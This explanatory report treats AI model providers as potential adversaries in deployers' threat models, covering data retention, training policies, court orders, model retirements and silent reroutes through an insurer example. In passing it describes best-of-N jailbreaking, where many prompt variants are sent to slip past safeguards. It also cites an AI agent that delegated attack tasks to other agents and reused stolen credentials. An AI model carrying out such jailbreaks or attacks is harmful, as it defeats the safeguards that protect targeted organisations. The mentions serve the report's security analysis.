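# The AI provider as adversary in the threat models of AI deployers

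## What it means to treat the model provider as an adversary

Many companies and public bodies build products on AI models that another company trained and runs. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model and controls the terms on which others use it. The deployer is the organisation that builds on the model. While the deployer's product is running, the provider can change what it does with the deployer's data, how the model behaves, and who may use the model at what price, often without any customer's individual agreement.

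Security engineers examine this kind of dependence by writing a threat model, which describes what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, what that party can do, and what the organisation assumes about it. They call that party an "adversary", a term that covers anyone whose ability to cause harm is worth examining, whether or not they intend to cause it.

### One request, there and back

An insurer might use a hosted model to sort incoming claims. The model runs on computers the insurer doesn't control, and the insurer reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe, the insurer's software assembles a prompt containing the policyholder's account of what happened, the relevant policy clauses, perhaps a plumber's invoice, and an instruction to sort the claim as "pay", "investigate" or "refuse". It adds the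 name of the model to use and a key that identifies the insurer's account, then encrypts the request and sends it.

When an insurer sends a claim to an AI model, encryption protects it only until it reaches the provider's servers, because the model needs readable text to work on. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, contrasts this with a video call between patient and doctor. The video company only carries the conversation, whereas an AI service has to process the content itself and often stores it. The insurer may also have to examine a second company. If it uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor of its data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

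When a request arrives, the provider's systems check the API key, and the provider can refuse the request at this point. It may have suspended the insurer's account. The insurer may have asked for a model that the provider reserves for others. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three that only approved partners can use. Or the provider may have retired the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to it fail after the retirement date.

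If the request gets through, a router directs it, safety classifiers check it for forbidden uses, and the model computes an answer. The insurer's protection at this stage is the pinned version, a dated release that the provider promises to keep serving unchanged until a stated retirement date. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, however, this promise covers only the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output). They stay constant under a given model name, including newer names that don't show a date. The router, the classifiers and the sampling logic that selects the words of the answer can all change, and updates to them occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same name. Some older Claude models also have short aliases that point to the newest dated release, so an insurer that used one would be agreeing in advance to be moved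 to later releases.

In an ordinary hosted service, nothing technical stops the provider from going much further. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a dishonest provider could do: run a cheaper model than the one it bills for, return stored answers to similar requests, or rewrite the output to steer the customer's decisions. In each case, the insurer would see a plausible answer, supposedly from the right model. The risk is greater if the insurer lets the model act on its own answers, for example by issuing payments, because whoever controls the output then controls the payments.

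A provider may keep a customer's data after answering a request. OpenAI does not train on what customers send through its API unless they opt in, but by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Customers with more sensitive data can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. Even then, there are exceptions. Anthropic may keep content where the law requires it, and for up to two years where its automated safety systems have flagged it. Its batch service, which takes many requests at once and returns the answers later, stores data for 29 days and is not covered by zero retention, but the API does not block zero-retention customers from using it. If an insurer with zero retention moved its claim sorting to overnight batches, its data would be stored and no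 error would alert it.

Most of this power disappears if the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model and run it without the maker's cooperation. The maker then cannot read the insurer's claims, swap the model or cut off access. It could still have built in malicious behavior before releasing the model. Rescorla points out that a customer cannot in practice inspect the weights for a malicious design, so a model might behave well under test and badly in use. If the insurer pays another company to host the model, that company becomes its provider, with most of the same powers.

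### Why the provider usually sits inside the trusted boundary

The insurer's threat model starts with the assets it needs to protect: the claimants' personal details, the accuracy and consistency of the sorting, and the ability to keep processing claims at an affordable cost. The provider can see the claims, alter how they are sorted, and refuse to process them. The threat model also depends on assumptions about which components will behave as specified. Engineers draw a trust boundary around those components and largely leave them out of the analysis.

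Published AI threat models tend to place the model provider inside the trust boundary. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, traces attacks on an application built around a language model, most of which depend on the model taking in data that an attacker controls. It classes the model itself as a potential threat actor, but not the company that serves it. Google's *Risks* lists fifteen dangers in AI systems and the parties who can mitigate each one. It assigns the "model creator" to mitigate the collection or retention of more user data than policy permits, so it relies on the provider to prevent its own violations. Its entry on loss of service covers attackers who flood a model with queries, but not a provider that withdraws the model.

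There are decent reasons for the habit. Engineers use lists like these to decide what to fix, and an engineer at the insurer can filter inputs but cannot fix the provider. The habit is also older than generative AI. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) was written for the Internet Architecture Board after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. It notes that internet standards had traditionally left out of scope attacks in which a party with legitimate access hands over data or keys, because they happen outside the protocol.

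Some work on threat modeling does count the provider as a possible adversary. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft guide, gives the example of a malicious machine-learning service that plants a backdoor in a customer's model. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes an insider at the cloud or model company who changes the model or reads sensitive information. The review uses the risk list from OWASP, a security project, elsewhere, but gives no matching OWASP category for this threat. Such an insider usually breaks the company's rules, but a deployer has at least as much reason to worry about changes that the company adopts as policy.

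### The provider's possible postures

Security research offers several standard assumptions, or postures, about how much of its power a provider will use. A *trusted* provider does what it promised, so the insurer needs to worry only about accidents and break-ins. An *honest but curious* party (cryptographers also say "semi-honest") follows the agreed procedure but learns whatever it can from the messages it receives. Under this assumption, the insurer gets correct answers from the right model. It should expect the provider to learn from anything it sends, such as its claim volumes or the wording it uses to catch fraud, so the remedy is to send less.

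A *malicious* party may do anything in its power, which is how Jin and colleagues model a "misbehaving or compromised" cloud company. The assumption is safe, but it rules out no behaviour, so an insurer that took it literally would have to verify every answer or give up hosted models.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, proposes a middle ground between adversaries that follow the protocol and adversaries that deviate from it in any way they like. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. The model is meant to suit business, where being caught would be too embarrassing for a company to risk. The deterrence factor ε is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the paper's basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it,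 which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10.

The same reasoning applies to a supplier. If it would gain G by cheating and lose L if exposed, and the probability of being caught is ε, cheating is worthwhile whenever G > εL. A customer who would catch one cheat in ten is therefore safe only if the supplier would lose at least ten times what it stood to gain. If the customer never checks, ε is close to zero, and the supplier's reputation protects the customer only when a leak or a lawsuit exposes the cheating. Aumann and Lindell similarly note that a difference that could be found in principle doesn't help an honest party who has no practical way of finding it.

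An *opportunistic* provider keeps its word but uses everything its contract allows. This posture fits commercial life better than cheating does, because a supplier's contract often leaves it so much room that it has no need to cheat. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after written notice. Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models and "may modify or withdraw" the arrangement. These clauses show how far an opportunistic company could go, not that either company is opportunistic, and both companies give safety reasons for their retention rules. An opportunistic provider's changes would be lawful and mostly announced, and would come when it has something to gain from them, for instance when its costs rise. The insurer can forecast a fair number of them by reading the terms.

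The *compelled* provider acts under a court order, sanctions or a government demand, largely regardless of its own wishes. Barnes and colleagues use the word "collaborator" for a legitimate participant that passes information to an attacker, knowingly or not. They observe that a government may be able to compel participation within its borders but will find foreign collaborators much harder to recruit. Rescorla gives the example of OpenAI, which a court ordered to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. What a provider can be compelled to do therefore depends on where it is and what it has stored. An authority that takes an interest in the insurer today can obtain last month's claims if the provider still holds them. Zero data retention removes most of that history, but it doesn't stop sanctions from forcing a provider to cut off a customer.

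The insurer need not make the same assumption about the provider on every issue. It might reasonably trust the provider to serve the right model, but expect it to act opportunistically on price and plan for it being compelled to hand over stored claims.

### Three kinds of change, five questions

The provider's powers to see, alter and refuse give rise to three kinds of change. A change in data use affects what the provider keeps, for how long, who may read it and whether it trains models on it. A change in behaviour means that the same request gets a different answer. A change in access terms affects who may use the model, for what purposes and at what price. Of any such change a deployer can ask:

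1. Can the provider do it?
2. Does the provider gain from it?
3. Does the contract allow it?
4. Would the deployer notice?
5. How fast could the deployer leave?

Suppose the insurer has zero data retention and wants to use Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has designated this a "Covered Model", so it keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default on every platform that offers the model. Anthropic can impose this, and it gains a safeguard because some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives much the same reason for a new monitoring system, though that system is meant to work without giving up zero retention. Anthropic reserves the power to designate Covered Models and leaves its other models under the customer's existing agreement. The insurer would notice the change at once, because the API is set up to reject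 requests to Covered Models from accounts with retention switched off. It doesn't have to leave Anthropic yet. Unless it qualifies for the temporary exemption, it can keep its privacy terms by staying on an older model until that model retires, but it will gradually fall behind customers who use newer ones.

Suppose the provider adjusts a safety classifier, and the model starts responding to claims that mention an assault with refusals or vaguer language. The provider can make this change, and its documentation may well have warned of it, but the insurer may have trouble noticing. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask how they would know if a system's outputs were wrong without raising any errors. An insurer that cannot answer this question cannot use an exit plan, because it will not know when to start it.

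A provider's use of data is harder to check than a model's answers, which a deployer can at least test. Once the data has been sent, Rescorla writes, the user has "no real way of verifying" how the provider uses it. Changes of access or price are easy to notice, because requests fail or invoices grow. Their effect depends almost entirely on how fast the insurer can switch providers, and lock-in, the state in which switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave, can delay or prevent the switch.

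### The objection to the word

The insurer's managers may well dislike this exercise. They chose the provider and rely on its engineers for support, and a document that names it as an adversary could damage a relationship that depends on cooperation. The label can also seem unfair, since a provider may tighten its terms to stop someone else's misuse.

Treating the provider as an adversary concerns its capability, not its motive. A provider with excellent intentions can still receive a court order, and its intentions can change with its owners and budget while it remains on the request path. (Whether a supplier's intent matters in law is a separate question, which is part of the dispute over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude as a supply chain risk.) Asking what the provider would gain does bring in something like motive, but only as incentive, which the insurer can judge from the provider's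 business without judging its character. Honest providers stand to benefit too. Jin and colleagues note that a provider currently has no means of proving that it ran the model and the training it sold, and an honest company would like to be able to give customers that evidence.

The objection is partly right about cost. Aumann and Lindell consider protection against a fully malicious party excessive for many settings, and an insurer that demanded it from every supplier would spend heavily and annoy people for little benefit. The insurer would do better to concentrate on changes that the provider would profit from and could make without the insurer noticing. If "adversary" still causes offence in a document that the provider will read, the insurer can write "supplier" instead, as long as it keeps the five questions.

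## How providers change what they keep and learn from customer data

When an insurer sends a claim to an AI provider, the provider can store the claim, scan it with software for signs of misuse, let an employee read it, or train a model on it. Contracts set separate rules for each use, so a provider can change one rule without changing the others. The common promise not to train on customers' data still allows the provider to store, scan and read it.

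### Storing, screening, reading, training

Zero data retention limits what a provider stores, but the provider still screens customer data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts it doesn't store, so it may have a record that a claim looked suspicious but no copy of the claim itself.

OpenAI's table of API functions has "No" in the training column for every function, but the storage entries vary widely. For example, OpenAI keeps nothing from an audio transcription but keeps uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them.

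OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, and its staff's access to the stored content then depends on which of two kinds of retention it applies. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI encrypts the content and keeps its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. An insurer that lost zero retention would need to know which kind applied, because under Safety Retention OpenAI's staff could read a claimant's medical history if the classifiers flagged it.

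### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the 30-day retention rule to both from that day, including on other companies' clouds. Personal account holders saw no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected only the customers who had taken the most trouble over privacy, organisations with zero data retention.

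Some of those customers had never dealt with Anthropic directly. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that with every earlier model on Amazon Bedrock, prompts had stayed inside Amazon's systems and the model's maker never saw them. Bedrock had passed its customers' legal and security reviews because of that guarantee. Fable 5 allowed only one setting, which shared data with Anthropic. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warned customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". An insurer that had picked Bedrock to keep its claims data from Anthropic now had to either accept the sharing or go without Fable 5.

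Amazon later adopted a compromise. When Fable 5.1 came out at the end of August, Bedrock customers no longer had to share anything with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of the launch announcement. AWS would store the prompts itself for up to 30 days, the same period as before, and Amazon's staff, rather than Anthropic's, could review the claims in them.

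Anthropic gives examples of misuse that it can catch only by examining requests together. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Software that judges each request alone and then discards it can't detect repeated attempts by the same person. Anthropic also wants to catch attackers who steal a customer's API key and turn the model against that customer's own systems or staff. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) considered this the more grounded argument, since Anthropic reported seeing such attacks in production and catching several only by examining requests together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites another case from the company's September threat report, in which an AI agent used in an operation against roughly 50 organisations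 handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic. But OpenAI, which had strong commercial reasons to dispute the diagnosis, agreed with it in its August response.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. These limits are weaker than they could be because customers don't know what triggers a flag. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for treating something as unsafe. An insurer whose arson claims describe in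 detail how somebody started a fire can only guess how often a reviewer will open one.

Customers objected quickly. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which relied on a report in The Verge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions.

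Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said, by August, that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also expected the rule to endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A provider looking for an excuse to collect data would probably not have described the policy that way, and Microsoft's reaction suggests that the commercial risk was real. This makes the safety motive more believable, but it also means that a deployer would not have predicted the change by asking what the provider stood to gain.

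### OpenAI's answer, and Anthropic's revision

Competitors did not follow. In a post on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI named no rival but said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the post as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

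OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by an AI consultancy, goes through the steps:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule picks it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer may not delete them sooner.
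3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. If the automated checks find a problem, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert without the text behind it.

So "zero" describes what OpenAI holds. The customer may have to keep and secure a month of encrypted records that it would otherwise not have kept. The DeepLearning.AI article cautions that promising staff cannot see the content "is not the same as 'our systems can't see it'". OpenAI's software must decrypt and read a claim to scan it, wherever the claim is stored. US law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero retention.

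Anthropic soon changed course and in September announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer keeps the 30 days of data in its own cloud account and can use its own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including the large US banks. Regulated firms had told Anthropic that any human reviewing a flagged conversation had to be on their own staff, because their rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's software now scans the traffic and sends its flags to the customer, whose staff handle them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

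It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the revision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* credits the customers, and notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan a day after OpenAI's post, so Anthropic had probably begun work on it before the post. The revision weakens part of the original case for the rule. The safety argument explains why someone must keep the data for a month, but not why it must be Anthropic, although in June Anthropic had no system to offer that let customers hold the data themselves.

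Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could hold their own prompts and responses. Pogorelec lists the Anthropic, Amazon and Google platforms as supported and says Microsoft's will follow. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

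As of early December 2026, the 30-day minimum remains the default for all six Covered Models. Eligible organisations can move to the new system. Anthropic offers some of them temporary zero retention while they wait, but only for their own internal business applications. An insurer might therefore qualify for zero retention when sorting claims but not for a chatbot that talks to policyholders. Because Anthropic may "modify or withdraw the arrangement", including in response to misuse, an organisation could lose zero retention while its application is in use.

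None of the arrangements in the table lets the provider train on the content without the customer's permission, but they differ in almost everything else.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer, for 30 days, if OpenAI's system flags or samples it | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
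| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, if its classifiers flag it | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers if flagged; on Bedrock, Amazon's staff |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The customer's staff |

### New terms for a new model

The analyst firm Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the June rule "overrides existing zero-retention agreements". Anthropic told customers that everything on its other models "stays under the current terms". Both statements are accurate, because Anthropic attached the new condition to the new models without amending anyone's contract. An insurer kept every protection it had negotiated as long as it stayed on Claude Opus 4.8, and accepted the new condition if it switched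 on a new model.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, gave its business customers this choice. Its coding assistant, Copilot, offers several Claude models, and GitHub left Fable 5 off until an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2026). Enabling it counted as acknowledging the 30-day data retention. The other Claude models in Copilot continued under zero retention.

This is formally consent, and it is better than a silent change to a running service. But the alternative gets worse with time, and once Anthropic has retired the older models, the insurer's zero-retention agreement may cover only models that nobody can use. Anthropic has designated new Covered Models three times since June, each time with the release of a new Fable and a new Mythos. The designation also depends on capability, so Anthropic's cheaper models could be designated too if they become as strong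 as Fable 5. An insurer with a zero-retention agreement should therefore record which models the agreement covers and when the last of them is due to retire.

Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention in any workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) where Covered Models are accessible, unless the customer has one of the exemptions. An insurer that turns on retention in its main workspace to try Fable could therefore lose zero retention there for its older models. It can avoid this by using Fable in a separate workspace, or in a separate subscription on Microsoft's cloud.

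A deployer's data may be retained because a supplier changed models. Forrester warns that any software supplier can turn on a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers have decided anything. If the insurer buys a document-reading tool that runs on Claude, and the toolmaker upgrades to Fable, the insurer's claims might then be stored for a month. Rejected requests would have alerted a direct customer, but here they would have gone to the toolmaker, which would have enabled retention to fix them.

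OpenAI has the same power, because alongside its August pledge it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models. So the companies differ more in how they have used that power than in whether they have it.

### Changes to individual accounts

Changes to training have so far mostly affected individual users. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that the company would train on conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users turned the setting on, and now it would do so unless they turned it off.

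Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by a deadline whether to allow training on their chats in order to keep using Claude. On 17 September, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), from a law firm, still gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's notice now gives 8 October, which makes about six weeks' warning instead of a month. Anthropic keeps the conversations of users who agreed to training for five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. The change covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed, and it exempted the API and business, government and education plans.

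GitHub announced a similar change on 25 March 2026. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, from 24 April it would train on the prompts, outputs and code snippets of people using Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* also lists file names and repository structures. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, argued that data from real usage improves the models, and cited tests in which users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions as a result of training on data from Microsoft's employees.

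GitHub gave users 30 days' notice and honoured earlier opt-outs. Opting out stops further collection, but GitHub did not promise to remove data it had already gathered, and it set no retention period in the announcement. It may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt.

GitHub says it doesn't train on businesses' data because its data protection agreements with them rule that out. Businesses probably get such agreements because they have more bargaining power. A bank has lawyers and a large account that it can move to another provider, while a person on a monthly plan is shown a pop-up. A business's prompts also contain a lot of other people's information, which it may have no right to hand over for training. Providers don't favor business customers in every case, though. The thirty-day rule burdened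 businesses more, because individuals had no zero retention to lose.

However, the exemption depends on the account, and employees have accounts of their own. Anthropic's 2025 terms cover its programming tool, Claude Code, when someone uses it through a personal plan. If one of the insurer's developers fixes the claims software at home on a personal Pro account and pastes in a real claim to reproduce an error, the developer's own setting determines whether Anthropic may train on it. If the setting allows training, Anthropic may keep the conversation for five years, whatever the insurer's agreement says about zero retention. Nobody else at the insurer would have seen the developer's pop-up.

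Copilot creates the same gap. GitHub does not train on the code stored in private repositories, but it may train on the snippets that pass through Copilot when a developer with a personal subscription works in one.

### When a court changes the retention period

An outside order may also force a provider to change what it stores. In 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the order covered even conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had not revised its policy and had nothing obvious to gain, but the order overrode the policy that users had relied on when they deleted their chats.

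The preservation order required OpenAI to store data but did not change its promises about training. But stored data can be demanded later, and in the same litigation a court ordered OpenAI to disclose the more than 20 million logs that Rescorla mentions. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. Zero retention protects customers better than any deletion schedule, since a court cannot order a company to preserve data it does not hold.

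The thirty-day rule removes that protection. Moving the data to the customer's cloud account should help, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could order those logs to be handed over in a suit against the AI company. The insurer should ask its lawyers before assuming that a court couldn't.

### Do providers learn from their business customers?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies give AI providers both money and knowledge, because they must reveal what they know to get useful answers. He considers the "exhaust" of everyday use the most valuable part of that knowledge. When an experienced claims handler corrects the model about which kinds of water damage suggest a slow leak, the correction may contain know-how that the insurer has never written down. Nadella warns that companies lose such knowledge to providers, who reserve the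 right to learn from it.

In *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, Friedman checked whether the main providers' standard business terms let them use the handler's correction to improve a general model. The provider would have to log the correction, keep it, select it for training, and build it into a later version. The contracts generally prohibit that last step without consent. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". OpenAI may use customer content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its products unless the customer explicitly agrees. Google and Microsoft make comparable commitments, and AWS says that Bedrock traffic is not used to train Amazon's models or anyone else's. These are the default terms, and large customers can negotiate different ones.

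So the published terms contradict the strong version of the claim. A provider that secretly trained on an insurer's claims data would be breaking its contract. An outsider can't tell from the contracts whether any provider does this, but secret training looks like a bad decision for the provider. One customer's claims data is worth little to a general model, and exposure, even if unlikely, would be ruinous for a company that earns most of its money from businesses.

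The thirty-day rule permits no training, but the provider would need fewer steps to train on an insurer's claims because it or its cloud partner has already logged and kept the data. Zero retention gives the insurer a practical barrier to training as well as a contractual one. After the switch to thirty-day retention, the insurer relies more heavily on the contract.

A weaker version of Nadella's claim holds, because providers can learn from aggregate usage, from what customers ask for, and from safety analysis. Forrester reported in June that Anthropic would not train new Claude models on the retained data but would use it for safety purposes, including reducing false alarms in its safeguards. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic trains neither models nor classifiers on the content under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so customers who move to the new system prevent that kind of learning too.

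Nadella proposes that each company keep its records, corrections and test results inside a boundary it controls. Friedman largely agrees, but observes that this is also a good sales pitch for a cloud platform, which Microsoft sells. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, now learns by default from individual programmers in much the way that Nadella warns about.

Feedback is the exception an insurer is most likely to overlook. OpenAI's agreement gives the company broad rights over feedback that customers volunteer. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send Anthropic the whole conversation, which it may use for research or training. A claims handler who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer may therefore send Anthropic the policyholder's file, unless the insurer's administrator has disabled the button.

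## How a provider can change a model's behaviour after adoption

An insurer that has settled what data its provider may keep still depends on the provider for the model's answers. The model may label a claim "pay" in March and label the same claim "investigate" in May, even though the insurer has changed nothing. The provider may have retired the earlier model version, as it announced months before, or a few of its servers may have an undetected fault. Pinning a model version protects well against some of these causes but hardly at all against others.

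| What changes | What the deployer sees | Usual notice | Does a pinned version protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version retires | Requests fail, or another model answers them | Two to six months, less for previews | Only until the retirement date |
| An alias moves to a newer version | New behaviour under the old name | Two weeks at best | Yes |
| The provider's own instructions | A different tone, length or slant | Usually none | No, but deployers who write their own instructions largely escape |
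| Safety classifiers | More refusals, or fewer | Usually none | No |
| Routing between models | Answers of uneven quality | Usually none | Yes, unless the router fails |
| Compression and other serving changes | Slightly worse or odd answers | None | Partly |

### Retirement

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, announced its retirement on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it 61 days later, which is a typical timeline. Anthropic schedules each of its current public models to last at least a year, so an insurer that pins a new one can count on about twelve months of constant weights but may have only the last two to test a successor. In 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice for both Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but it has given roughly 60 days for every public Claude model whose retirement it has announced since December 2025.

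The insurer could also miss the notice. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own dates.

OpenAI promises more time. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. It kept to this with GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that the model would leave the API on 11 December. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is half the promised notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI's entry gives no reason.

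The named replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token (the unit of text by which providers bill) than any of the four. But by default it reasons before answering, which according to Digital Matters can raise the total cost despite the lower token price, slow responses, and break older code that lets the model call other software.

Deployers who have adapted a model lose more. Suppose the insurer had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini by training it further on several thousand of its own settled claims. The fine-tuned version stops working on the same day as the underlying model. The insurer can't simply repeat the training on a newer model, because OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning, and even active customers can't start new jobs after 6 January. OpenAI is also shutting down its dashboard for testing models on 30 November, in the middle of this run of retirements. It announced the shutdown in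 June and directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo, but a deployer who built its tests on the dashboard has to rebuild them elsewhere before it can use them to judge the replacement model.

Sometimes a deployer can't use the recommended replacement. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the operator of a family wellness app explains that its data must be processed in Canada. The models Google recommended in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to run only in American, European or "global" locations, so switching to one would have broken a privacy commitment.

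Providers can remove controls as well as models. Many deployers use a low setting for temperature, a parameter that controls how random the choice of each word is, so that similar claims get similar answers. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the API version it issued in October 2026, and requests that include them now return an error. Google had deprecated the same three settings in July. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, which gives deployers looser control.

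How long a deployer can use a model also depends on the product they access it through. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, including from the customised assistants, called GPTs, that customers had built on it. It stays available in the API until April 2027. A claims team that had built its sorter as a GPT would have had the model for about a quarter as long as a team using the API.

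### When the name stays and the model changes

A provider can quickly move a deployer that uses an alias to a newer model. Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that the company's aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and advised customers to name specific versions in production. Google's "latest" names work similarly, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. In January 2026 Google switched its "gemini-pro-latest" alias to a preview model, which moved deployers using that alias onto a version Google could withdraw at short notice.

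Deployers can avoid this by requesting a model by a fixed name, but only if the provider keeps that name tied to the same model. In its guide, Google advises most production apps to use a "stable" model, says that these "usually don't change", and gives Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was then eight weeks old and still on an introductory price that Google had said would run to the end of December. Google had not announced either switch in its changelog beforehand.

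Google then closed the older Gemini 2.5 models to new users on 18 September, but told existing users that the models were "not deprecated" and would continue "until further notice". On 2 November it announced that it would reroute requests for these models to newer ones from 1 December. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite, charged at the new models' rates. Google warned that the rerouting "may cause breaking changes".

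Firerun considers a reroute worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces errors on the first day, while a reroute mostly produces normal-looking answers from a model the customer never tested. Some deployers would disagree, since a shop is probably better off with an untested successor running its chatbot than with no chatbot. For the insurer, though, a reroute is worse. If requests fail, its staff sort claims by hand for a few days, whereas a quiet change in what counts as suspicious could affect thousands of policyholders before anyone checked. The insurer can partly protect itself by recording the model name returned with each answer, if the provider reports it accurately.

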